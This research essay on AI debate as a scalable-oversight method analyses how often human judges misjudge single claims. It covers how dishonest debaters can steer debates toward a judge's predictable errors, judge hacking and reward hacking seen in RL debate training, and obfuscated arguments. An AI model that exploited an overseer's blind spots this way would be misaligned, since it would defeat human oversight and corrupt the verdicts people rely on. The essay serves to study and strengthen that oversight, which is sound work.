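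Wikipedia is about the easiest source of sentences that can stand alone, since its authors write for strangers. Choi and colleagues found in a pilot study that news and fiction were substantially harder. Within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles were harder than articles about popular subjects, and the researchers left out plot summaries. A technical debate would therefore probably produce more claims that can't stand alone than Wikipedia does.

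People also disagree about when a sentence is complete. Annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence was repairable, but mostly because nearly all the sentences were. Their kappa score was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers' own score was 0.51. Two of the researchers also inspected rewrites of 100 sentences and rated 78.5% of the human-written rewrites as sufficient and correct.

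### When missing context changes the verdict

A claim can lose its context and still look complete. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. On its own, the claim that Ann Jansson won that medal seems true, because a checker can find evidence about someone else with the same name.

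The experiment measured the effect on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. It compared the bare atomic claims with three kinds of rewrite. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. The checker was a small language model that current systems have long overtaken, so the differences between rows matter more than the scores.

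| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims | Still ambiguous, in a sample of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | Not inspected |
| Rewritten sparingly | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 76% |
| Rewritten freely | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 28% |
| Rewritten to tell namesakes apart | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 24% |

Adding context improved accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, and it helped most with unsupported claims. But the better rewrites roughly doubled the claim's length, and about a quarter of them were still ambiguous.

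Later methods lose less context. Claimify, a system from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), extracts claims with a language model and flags ambiguous passages that the context can't clarify. The source text supported 99% of the claims Claimify extracted, and Claimify was less likely than the competing methods to drop context that the verdict depended on.

*VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of a system for veterinary questions. Of 120 passages that the system had split into claims, 11 had problems. Five had shifted slightly in meaning, and two contained a reference that no longer resolved. Correcting the faulty splits changed the overall scores by only 0.006 on average, and *VetScore* calls the problems mostly minor. That is fair for a score averaged over many claims, but the outcome of a debate depends on a single leaf claim, so a slight shift in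 that claim's meaning can decide the debate.

Smaller claims aren't always easier to check, either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into atomic facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialised checkers, and cost two to four times as much. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers do best with claims larger or smaller than those their splitting method produces. *CREDENCE* (2026) lists earlier systems that gained accuracy from splitting, but also cites evidence from Hu and colleagues (2025) that very fine splitting can do harm. Splitting too little also causes errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the system repeatedly failed to split a statement with several parts, then accepted the whole statement because the evidence supported some of them.

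The mixed results may depend on which evidence comes with each sub-claim. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim improved accuracy only when each sub-claim came with evidence chosen for it. When every sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not improve accuracy on two of the datasets and could make verdicts worse. The paper leaves to future work the question of whether splitting helps human fact-checkers or just gives them more to keep in mind.

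### Putting the context back

Attaching the missing context to the leaf repairs all four losses in principle, since a note can name the system, give the definition, state the assumption and specify how exact the answer must be. But it also makes the leaf longer. Human rewriters in Choi and colleagues' study lengthened sentences by about 24%, and most of what they added only made clear who or what a sentence was about. Definitions and assumptions add further length, because they accumulate with each level of the tree.

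A debate could show the judge the entire path from the main claim to the leaf. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, each debater could write 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections per round, so ten rounds come to at most 10,000 characters, which most people can read in under ten minutes. The amount of reading grows with the depth of the tree, not its total size, so debate keeps most of its advantage. But the path leaves out the evidence in neighbouring branches. In the drug trial, the judge would see "200 patients" next to "80% of patients" and still find nothing odd, because the mismatch shows only when someone compares the enrolment list with the results table.

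Adding context can also cause a true claim to be judged unsupported. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of an album called "Blackpink in Your Area". To make the claim "The album was released in 2018" self-contained, a rewriter might produce "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". A source that confirms the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation no longer supports the claim. In tests with artificial evidence, 1.7% to 9.6% of claims contained an unnecessary added detail that changed the verdict from "supported" to "not supported". Other additions are essential, such as adding "in the US" to "All taxes must be paid by April 15".

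Debaters can instead fix their definitions in advance. If both had agreed that a patient is anyone who received at least one dose, the honest debater could have attacked the 80% figure straight away. This restores lost definitions and many lost references. It does little for temporary assumptions, which change as the argument moves along, or for the required precision, which depends on the claim above. Debaters must also foresee which words will matter, which is hard when the word is as ordinary as "patients". Barnes and colleagues' rules let a debater label a piece of text with a number and refer back to it. The judge could trust that the number stood for exactly that text, but the text's meaning could still change. Formal languages go further by requiring every term to be defined before it is used.

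Letting the judge ask for context avoids attaching context that nobody needs. It works well for a pronoun, because the judge can see that something is missing. It could also recover a definition, an assumption or a standard of precision, but only if the judge thinks to ask. The readers of the "rich kids" quotation already had a plausible interpretation, so they had little reason to ask. A tool like Claimify could flag some of these cases, but probably not the one in the drug trial, where each document on its own makes the meaning of "patients" seem clear. If a dishonest debater answers the judge's question, they already know which claim is under attack and can give whichever meaning is convenient.

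### Questioning a copy of the debater

Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination to remove that advantage. The reset copy dates from just after the opponent wrote the statement in question, and the question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. The questioner can repeat this about ten times outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchange the questioner chooses to show.

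In the drug trial, the honest debater could ask a copy whether "patients" includes people who stopped taking the drug early. If the copies consistently answer yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that 80% of patients recovered. If they consistently answer no, the honest debater attacks the claim that there were 200 patients. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

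The same method extends to arguments too large for the judge to read. Suppose two debaters dispute a computation with so much memory that they can describe its state only vaguely. The dishonest debater claims that the computation passes from state X through Y to Z. A huge number of readings of Y may fit X, and a huge number may fit Z, but none fits both. The honest debater then can't find which half contains the error by asking a manageable number of ordinary questions. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask early copies of the dishonest debater about individual bits of Y. If the copies answer consistently, it is as if the dishonest debater had written down the whole computation at the start, and the dispute narrows to one step as usual. If the dishonest debater later gives a different value for a bit, an early copy's answer exposes the change.

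In the theory of AI debate, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, while NEXP includes problems whose solutions are far too long for any judge to read. Both the PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

The practical evidence is much thinner. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed promising in several examples from their physics debates. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so whenever one gave an answer the other hadn't expected, the two replayed the debate from an earlier point. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. They also designed, but hadn't tried, a version with teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question.

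Barnes and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, a dishonest debater might stay so vague that none of its answers is specific enough to attack or contradict. They hope this would backfire, because a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to use it later. Second, a debater does best by being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move without agreeing on it in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change), so training might never converge.

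Cross-examination works best against shifting definitions and references. It can also recover an assumption if the honest debater asks whether a claim is supposed to hold in general or only in the case under discussion. To find out how precise a claim needs to be, the honest debater has to ask the copy directly, for example whether its argument would still work if the server ran version 4.2.1.

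## How often people misjudge a single step

A judge can get a leaf claim wrong even when it comes with all its context and nobody picked it to be difficult. Accepting a false claim (false acceptance) hurts the honest debater attacking it, and rejecting a true claim (false rejection) hurts the honest debater defending it.

Debate experiments haven't measured either rate, but other researchers have asked lawyers, clinicians, programmers, mathematicians and students to judge claims about the size of a single debate step, mostly without anyone trying to fool them.

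### One sentence at a time

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest match to a judge's task. It is a collection of worked answers to hard questions in which experts marked the errors. One part covers US contract and evidence law, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language with a strict formal grammar. The legal questions came from a guide to the bar exam and the surgical ones from a textbook. The Lojban questions asked which of two sentences was grammatical.

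Each of the 113 questions had two possible answers. The researchers prompted both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to argue for each answer, so half of the 452 arguments defended the worse one. Nobody had trained the models to deceive.

Experts then flagged every sentence in each argument that made no logical sense, seemed untrue, seemed true but misleading, or had some other serious problem. Three lawyers reviewed each sentence in the legal arguments, and two experts reviewed each of the others. The researchers counted a sentence as flawed if at least two reviewers flagged it and as correct if none did. If only one reviewer flagged a sentence, they considered it ambiguous and left it out of the scoring.

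Recchia and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of further experts to see how well people do at this task. One expert judged each legal and Lojban sentence, while three clinicians judged each surgical sentence and the majority decided.

The lawyers accepted 36 of 196 flawed sentences (18.4%) and rejected 8 of 223 correct ones (3.6%). In Lojban, the experts accepted 13.3% of the flawed sentences and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. The clinicians accepted 10.3% and rejected 8.5%. The 10.3% is based on only four mistakes among 39 flawed sentences, and it reflects the majority judgment of three clinicians, so a single clinician may do worse.

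In law and Lojban, the experts overlooked errors far more often than they saw errors that weren't there. This is probably because readers accept a sentence unless they notice something wrong with it.

The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* gives these results as F1 scores: 0.907 for law, 0.921 for Lojban and 0.940 for surgery. It is tempting to subtract them from 1 and read the remainder as an error rate, but F1 measures something else:

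F1 = 2 × correct sentences accepted / (2 × correct sentences accepted + flawed sentences accepted + correct sentences rejected)

The F1 formula doesn't count flawed sentences that the expert caught, so the score depends heavily on how many correct sentences the sample contains. The surgery sample had 129 correct sentences and only 39 flawed ones, so someone who accepted every sentence without reading would score 0.87. Surgery has the highest F1 of the three, but the Lojban experts had the lowest error rate. They misjudged 7.7% of their sentences, compared with 8.9% for the clinicians and 10.5% for the lawyers.

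### Noticing an error and naming it

A judge can reject a false claim for a bad reason, so Recchia and colleagues also checked whether the experts' explanations matched the errors the original reviewers had described. The explanations matched for 58.7% of the flawed legal sentences, 86.7% of the Lojban ones and 84.6% of the surgical ones.

In Lojban and surgery, experts who noticed that a sentence was flawed nearly always gave the same reason as the reviewers. The lawyers flagged about 160 of their 196 flawed sentences but gave the same reason as the reviewers for only about 115, so their reasons differed for more than a quarter of the flawed sentences they flagged.

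Some of those explanations may have been good. A sentence can both misstate a legal rule and apply it to the wrong facts, and two lawyers might each mention one of these errors. A language model also did the matching, with instructions to accept only explanations that explicitly mentioned the same errors. The 58.7% is therefore probably too harsh, but it is unclear by how much.

If the judge only has to give a verdict, a bad reason for a correct one does no immediate harm. But if the debater can rephrase, a judge who rejected a sentence because of a harmless detail may accept a version that drops the detail and keeps the real error.

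The 2026 version also lists baselines for two collections of science and mathematics problems, 0.785 for GPQA Diamond Plus and 0.905 for Modified TheoremQA, but these measure o3, an OpenAI model, rather than people. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution and the flawed one side by side, asked for the first error in the flawed one, and recorded how often its answer matched that of the people who had prepared the solution. Even with the correct solution, o3 disagreed with those people on about a fifth of the science problems. Recchia and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to ambiguity, since readers can differ over whether a misleading but technically true statement is already an error.

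### Whole answers and short programs

Narrowing a dispute to one sentence should make judging easier. The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* gives an idea of how hard it is to judge a complete answer. Clinicians judged GPT-4's complete answers to exam questions. They could search the internet and took a median of 29 minutes per question. Recchia and colleagues kept the 222 questions on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the exam's answer key. A further clinician accepted 55.6% of the answers labelled flawed and rejected 8.1% of those labelled correct.

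The comparison with the surgical sentences isn't fair, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so many of the errors were plausible enough to mislead a capable model. The researchers didn't tell the clinicians until after question 149 that the model was right only about 20% of the time. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 45.6% to 57.6%, but the rest of the group didn't improve. A debate judge similarly knows that one of the two debaters is probably wrong, but not which one.

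Programmers did much better at judging short programs. Each program was meant to solve a small exercise, and half contained a bug. One was supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skipped any height equal to the one before it. Two programmers judged each program independently and had to supply either four test cases that it passed or one that it failed.

The two programmers agreed on 96.6% of the programs. After the researchers removed 15 unreliable cases, the second programmer accepted only 2.2% of the programs that the first had called faulty and rejected 0.9% of those that the first had called correct. It probably helped that a programmer who claimed to see a bug had to produce a test case on which the program failed.

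The same programmers then read arguments about the programs. They accepted 8.4% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict and rejected 6.6% of the sound ones. So they misjudged a few paragraphs of explanation more often than they misjudged the programs, even though they had already examined the programs.

### When experts are the answer key

Answers to the surgery and Lojban questions could be checked against textbooks and a parser, but individual sentences could be checked only against what other experts agreed on. When an expert disagrees with that consensus, either may be wrong.

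Suppose a judge gets 6% of sentences wrong and the answer key is wrong on 3%, independently. The two will differ on about 8.6% of sentences, so the judge's error rate will look higher than it is. But experts' mistakes are often not independent. Doctors with the same training, or lawyers who learned a rule from the same textbook, could easily make the same mistakes. If the judge shares every mistake in the key, the two will differ on only 3% of sentences, and the judge's error rate will look half as high as it is.

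Leaving out ambiguous sentences also lowers the measured error rate, presumably because a single expert is most likely to misjudge them. They made up about 20% of the legal and surgical sentences and 16% of the Lojban ones. For surgery, Recchia and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the effect. The two reviewers agreed on 168 of the 204 sentences in the first 20 arguments, and the three clinicians' majority differed from them on 15.

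If the clinicians got half of the other 36 sentences wrong, their error rate over all 204 would be 16% instead of 8.9%. If they got all 36 wrong, it would be 25%. The same calculation for law gives 18% and 28%. These figures are only guesses and bounds, because nobody established the right answers to the ambiguous sentences, and some may not have one.

The higher figures are more informative for debate, because a debate can't leave out the claims on which experts disagree. Someone has to judge whichever claim it reaches, and debaters have reasons to steer the debate towards a disputed one.

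### Steps in a proof

The truth should be easier to establish in mathematics, where a step either follows or doesn't. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators label 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that language models wrote to recent olympiad problems. Of the annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

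One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review then resolved disagreements. Grading took 90 minutes per solution on average and review another 63, or about 16 minutes per step in total. Pandit and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers overturned the first verdict, which would have been a direct estimate of how often one expert misjudges a step.

The labels also measure something slightly different from what a debate judge must decide. Any step that depends on an earlier mistake is labelled incorrect. If a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, the second step is labelled incorrect even though the addition is right. In a debate, the honest debater would attack the first step, and a judge who examined only the second should call it valid. The annotators also marked a step as incorrect if it relied on a result without enough justification, even when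 the result was true.

Other datasets label steps by different standards. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on steps of mathematical solutions. Their labellers could call a step positive, negative or neutral, and neutral included steps that were technically valid but misleading. The experts in *FindTheFlaws* had to flag such steps as flawed. Two careful people following these different instructions would therefore label the same misleading step differently without either being wrong.

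Later results with language models raise some doubt about the *Hard2Verify* labels. GPT-5 rejected 5.7% of the steps annotators called correct and accepted 21.3% of those they called incorrect, for a combined score of 85.8 out of 100. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave the same instructions to a newer model, GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3. A panel of five models that discussed the solutions scored 84.4. Scores might stop rising because the remaining errors are hard for every model, because models and annotators apply different standards, or because some of the labels are wrong. Distinguishing between these explanations would require people to recheck the disputed steps.

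Mathematicians don't always agree on what counts as a proof. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was a valid proof. About a quarter said it was, and the rest said it wasn't. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did.

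The mathematicians who accepted the argument usually stood by their verdict when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This suggests that they hadn't merely overlooked a gap. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. The experiment therefore gives no error rate, because we would have to choose a standard before calling either group wrong. It also used only one argument, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements arise.

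Students' mistakes look more like ordinary errors. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates about four short arguments for one theorem about whole numbers. Fewer than half of the students' verdicts were right at first, but about 80% were right by the end of the interviews, after they had reread and reconsidered the arguments. The sample is tiny, but the students evidently knew enough to judge most of the arguments and hadn't looked closely at first.

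### Facts about people

Many leaf claims will be simple facts that the judge can look up. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by language models into atomic claims and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. Two freelancers checked each claim in a tenth of the material, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those claims, depending on which system had written the biographies.

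If two people make mistakes independently, each with probability *e*, they disagree on a fraction 2*e*(1 − *e*) of verdicts with two options. Agreement of 88% to 96% then corresponds to individual error rates of about 6% to 2%.

A later check of the same labels produced a much higher figure. *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which uses a language model to check claims with Google searches. Its verdicts matched the freelancers' on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves, with unrestricted use of the internet, and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the freelancers in 19.

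If those 100 cases are typical, the freelancers were wrong on at least 76% of the 28% in dispute, or about 21% of all claims. They could also have been wrong on some of the claims where they agreed with SAFE.

The gap between 6% and 21% comes mostly from using different standards of truth. The freelancers had to say whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while Wei and colleagues used the whole internet. If Wikipedia doesn't mention a prize that someone really won, a freelancer who answers "not supported" has done the job correctly but is wrong by the second standard. Two freelancers would also agree about that prize, so measuring their agreement wouldn't expose the problem. A debate could avoid much of this by naming the source in the leaf claim, as in "this article says that she won the prize".

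### When the conclusion sounds right

Judges who have to check a decomposition step must decide whether a conclusion follows, regardless of whether they believe it. People find this surprisingly difficult. Consider this argument:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. If every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, the premises would still hold, but the conclusion would be false.

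Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave students arguments of this kind and told them to judge only whether the conclusion followed. The students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it was unbelievable. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Psychologists call this pattern *belief bias*.

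The correct answers aren't in dispute, because logic determines which arguments are valid. Each argument has two premises and requires no outside information. But the researchers designed the arguments to set logic against belief, so the 71% isn't typical of everyday reasoning, and the participants weren't trained judges. The experiment does show that a claim can be short, complete and unambiguous and still mislead most readers.

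The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* may have done something similar. In about half of the arguments that correctly classified a program as working or faulty, at least one programmer found a problem in the reasoning. When Recchia and colleagues looked more closely at such arguments, they found that usually only one of the two programmers had noticed a flaw. They suggest that errors are easier to find when an argument reaches the wrong conclusion. But these flaws were often subtle, so belief in the conclusion may not be why programmers missed them.

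### Slip, ignorance, vagueness or disagreement

Errors with different causes respond differently to more effort. With a *slip*, the judge has the knowledge to decide correctly but doesn't use it. One of the olympiad solutions that Wang and colleagues examined contains a step that invites a slip. It concerns the equation

r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0

and claims that every solution other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. The accompanying argument shows only that no other solution has an absolute value of exactly 1, which is easy to mistake for the full claim. But anyone who remembers school algebra can try k = 2. The equation becomes r² + r − 2 = 0, and one of its solutions is −2. A judge who thinks of testing a small case will reject the claim within a minute.

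More time doesn't help much when the judge lacks the knowledge. The clinicians who judged GPT-4's answers were qualified and could take as long as they liked, yet they accepted more than half of the flawed answers. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. On 97 of the original 319 questions, neither of the first two clinicians chose the answer in the key, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong. Differences between UK and US practice may also have contributed, since most of the clinicians were British and the exam was American.

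A *vague claim* can make judges look ignorant when they have only read it differently. For example, one lawyer might read "the letter may count as an acceptance" as "could in some circumstances" and another as "probably does here". They would then give different verdicts even though they agree completely about the law. A clearer sentence would remove the disagreement, so the drafting is more to blame than the judges.

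*Disagreement about standards* persists even when a claim is clearly worded. One reviewer of the 48 Lojban questions argued that in 18 of them neither of the two sentences was grammatical. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. Mathematicians disagreed about the calculus argument in the same way. The rules of a debate could settle such cases by setting a standard in advance, such as requiring proofs to justify every exchange of limits, but the verdict would then be correct only relative to that standard.

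The error rates above aren't broken down by cause. The programmers' low rates suggest that people rarely slip when they have to produce evidence for a verdict. In law and surgery, much of the vagueness and disagreement is probably in the ambiguous sentences, so the errors the researchers counted would mainly be slips and gaps in knowledge.

### The rates side by side

The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the researchers calculated them.

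| Claims | Judge | Answer key | False or flawed claims accepted | True or sound claims rejected | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about US law | One lawyer | Three other lawyers | 18.4% (9–28%) | 3.6% (1–6%) | Recchia and colleagues |
| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | Two other experts | 13.3% (10–17%) | 1.2% (0–3%) | Recchia and colleagues |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | Two other clinicians | 10.3% (5–15%) | 8.5% (5–12%) | Recchia and colleagues |
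| Short programs | One programmer | Another programmer | 2.2% (1–4%) | 0.9% (0–2%) | Recchia and colleagues |
| Arguments about programs | One programmer | Another programmer | 8.4% (6–11%) | 6.6% (4–10%) | Recchia and colleagues |
| Whole medical answers, chosen to be hard | One clinician | Exam key, backed by a clinician | 55.6% (48–63%) | 8.1% (1–15%) | Recchia and colleagues |
| Facts in biographies | One freelancer | Researchers, for 100 disputed claims | About 21% wrong overall | Included in the 21% | Wei and colleagues |
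| Syllogisms with a believable conclusion | Students | Logic | 71% | 11% | Evans and colleagues |
| Syllogisms with an unbelievable conclusion | Students | Logic | 10% | 44% | Evans and colleagues |

The intervals account only for the limited number of claims in each sample, not for mistakes in the answer key or the sentences that the researchers left out. Both could matter more than sample size.

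A competent, attentive judge would plausibly misjudge 1% to 6% of claims that they can test or look up in a source the claim names. The error rate could exceed 20% if the claim doesn't say which source counts.

Experts judging single sentences in their own field plausibly accept 10% to 20% of the flawed ones and reject 1% to 10% of the correct ones. When the sentences experts disagree about are included, a reasonable guess is that one expert misjudges 15% to 20% of all sentences, and a pessimistic guess is almost 30%. These estimates come from a handful of experts in three fields, who read each sentence as part of a whole argument. Someone who saw the sentence alone would probably do worse.

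How often people misjudge a one-step inference depends strongly on whether they believe its conclusion, so an average would be misleading. Untrained judges may be wrong anywhere from a tenth of the time to well over half. Training in logic should help, but the 1983 experiments don't show by how much.

No one has measured how often people misjudge steps in advanced mathematics. Pandit and colleagues thought four rounds of expert work were necessary, so a single reader with a few minutes would probably not do better than the lawyers and clinicians. When a leaf claim is about how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, there is often no agreed answer to measure errors against, so researchers can check only how well calibrated the judge is.

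## Which claim the debaters bring to the judge

Debaters don't pick the claim that a debate ends on at random, so a judge's average error rate may not match how often the verdict is wrong. If they did pick at random, a judge who gets 1% of claims wrong would give the wrong verdict 1% of the time. But training rewards debaters for winning, and a dishonest debater can win by ending the debate on a claim that the judge gets wrong. Even a judge who never makes a mistake isn't enough, because the flawed claim may never come up.

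### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes two distributions of questions, where a distribution is how often each question comes up. The *natural distribution* covers the questions people ordinarily meet, and the *induced distribution* covers the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. A person can be right about nearly all questions from the natural distribution and still get most of the induced distribution wrong.

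Suppose the engineer who has to say which version of a library a server runs answers 10,000 ordinary questions and gets ten wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. All ten are about servers on which someone has patched the library without changing its version number. Debaters then train against her verdicts. The dishonest debater wins only when the dispute ends on a patched server, so it learns to steer debates towards those servers. If 60% of debates end there, she will be wrong in 60% of debates, even though she is as careful as before.

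In this example, the hard questions are 600 times as common in debates as in ordinary work. In general, if no question is more than *K* times as common in debates as in ordinary work, the error rate in debates is at most *K* times the ordinary error rate. The ordinary error rate is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in debates unless something limits *K*, and training increases *K*.

Irving points out that developers can always learn the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. They could collect leaf claims from finished debates and have experts check the judge's verdicts on them, which would be a much more relevant test than an exam on ordinary questions. But the result would hold only for the debaters at that stage of training. With further training they would bring different claims, including any new ones on which the judge turned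 out to be weak.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, assumes that human answers reward correctness reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". For a trained system, that distribution has to include the claims that the trained debaters actually bring to the judge.

Errors can pile up in the judge's blind spots even if no debater looks for those blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes this effect in research written by AI agents. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and human reviewers notice 90 of them. If training on the reviewers' approval removes those 90, the reviewers' detection rate falls from 90% to zero, even though their ability to spot mistakes hasn't changed.

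### One bad leaf in a thousand

To see how much the choice of leaf can matter, imagine an argument tree 20 levels deep, in which every claim splits in two and the debaters take turns choosing which half to pursue. The tree has 2^20 leaves, a little over a million. The honest debater has a winning strategy, meaning a reply to every move the opponent can make that always leads to a leaf where a perfect judge would side with the honest debater.

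The strategy fixes ten of the 20 choices. The opponent makes the other ten freely and can therefore still reach 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. The honest debater needs the judge to be right about every one of them. If the judge gets each leaf wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^1024

That probability is about 64% if the judge's error rate is 0.1% and over 99.99% if the error rate is 1%. To bring the probability down to 1%, the judge could misjudge only about one leaf in 100,000, and the experts whose error rates researchers have measured make errors far more often than that.

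The calculation assumes that the dishonest debater foresees exactly which leaves the judge will get wrong, that the honest debater has no second winning strategy, and that the judge's errors are independent. The table shows how often the dishonest debater wins when one of these assumptions changes and the others hold.

| Situation | Judge wrong on 0.1% of leaves | Judge wrong on 1% of leaves |
|---|---|---|
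| All three assumptions hold | 64% | Over 99.99% |
| Opponent foresees a tenth of the errors | 10% | 64% |
| Opponent foresees none of the errors | 0.1% | 1% |
| Honest debater has two winning opening moves | 41% | Over 99.99% |
| Honest debater moves last and always has two good leaves to choose from | 0.1% | 10% |
| Errors come in blocks of 32 leaves | 3% | 28% |

Foresight makes the biggest difference. An opponent with none does no better than chance, so the average error rate is the right measure in that case. False alarms also make foresight less useful. Suppose the opponent recognises half of the judge's errors but also wrongly suspects 1% of the leaves that the judge would get right. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 1,024 leaves contain on average 0.5 recognised errors and ten false alarms, so an opponent who steers towards a suspected leaf reaches one that the judge gets wrong about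 5% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, this rises to about a third of the time.

Some human mistakes are easier for a debater to predict than others. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley distinguishes errors that are mostly random from those with causes such as manipulation, which can be very directed and predictable. A debater would find it hard to exploit a tired judge's slips but could exploit a false belief about contract law, which will produce the same wrong verdict every time. Doubly-efficient debate already relies on debaters to predict human answers, and a debater that can do this reliably will also be able to identify when the human would be wrong.

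A second winning strategy helps only if the honest debater also foresees the judge's errors and can avoid them. It helps far more at the very end of the tree than at the start. If the honest debater can open with either of two winning moves, the opponent needs a misjudged leaf behind both, but each move has 1,024 leaves behind it, so at an error rate of 1% both will almost certainly contain one. If the honest debater can choose between two good leaves at the very end, the opponent wins only if the judge would get both wrong. In the software debate, the honest debater would have such a choice if they could settle the last dispute either by looking up the version number or by running the function.

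Real errors are rarely independent. A physics judge who misunderstands buoyancy will get many leaves wrong in the same part of the tree and few elsewhere. If the judge gets each block of 32 leaves either all right or all wrong, the opponent has 32 separate chances to find an error instead of 1,024. This helps the honest debater at a given error rate. But a block of errors is also easier to discover than scattered ones, and a misconception that spoils one winning strategy may also spoil the alternative.

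Programs that play board games have a similar problem. They look some number of moves ahead, give each resulting position an imperfect score, and work backwards on the assumption that each player will choose their best move. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) discusses a large class of games in which looking further ahead makes a program less likely to find the right move. Researchers have suggested that this happens because the values of neighbouring positions are independent, or because all the wins lie at the same depth. In Abramson's experiment, deeper search made play worse when the program recognised wins only at the bottom of the game tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

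By analogy, a debate should be safer if it can stop once it reaches an easily judged claim. In a tree ten levels deep, the opponent can reach only 32 leaves, which gives the same 3% and 28% as the blocks of errors. Stopping early helps only if the judge is as good at judging the larger claims higher in the tree as the smaller ones below.

### Training against a fixed judge

Researchers have begun to observe how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters train. In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), one copy of a language model proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another criticises it, and a judge model decides whether the solution is valid. Training on these verdicts updates the debaters but not the judge.

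In the version where the critic spoke twice, a small judge model became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. Sometimes it agreed with a solution in its first turn and then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge, almost perfect at the start of training, also came to reject more correct solutions, though more gradually, so testing it only before training would have missed the problem.

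The results come from a single random seed, and the judges were models that judged whole solutions rather than the single claim a debate comes down to. The critic won through how it wrote as well as what it chose to attack. The proposed solutions became more accurate throughout training, even as the verdicts got worse.

Other experiments suggest that an opponent makes a judge harder to exploit. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a single model trained on a judge model's ratings of its mathematics. The ratings kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models trained by debating each other, ratings and accuracy rose together. *Debate with self-play best of n optimization* (2026) found that adding rounds of debate reduced overfitting to the judge where it occurred.

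This seems to contradict the tree calculation, in which every extra level gives the dishonest debater more ways to win. But the calculation includes only one effect of an extra round, which is to offer another choice of which claim to judge. That choice helps whichever debater better predicts the judge's errors. An extra round can also give the honest debater another chance to explain why the judge is about to make an error.

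### A flaw that nobody can find

In the cases so far, the dishonest debater could win only if the judge made a mistake. With an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater can win even if the judge would be right about every leaf, because the honest debater can't find the flawed leaf to bring to the judge.

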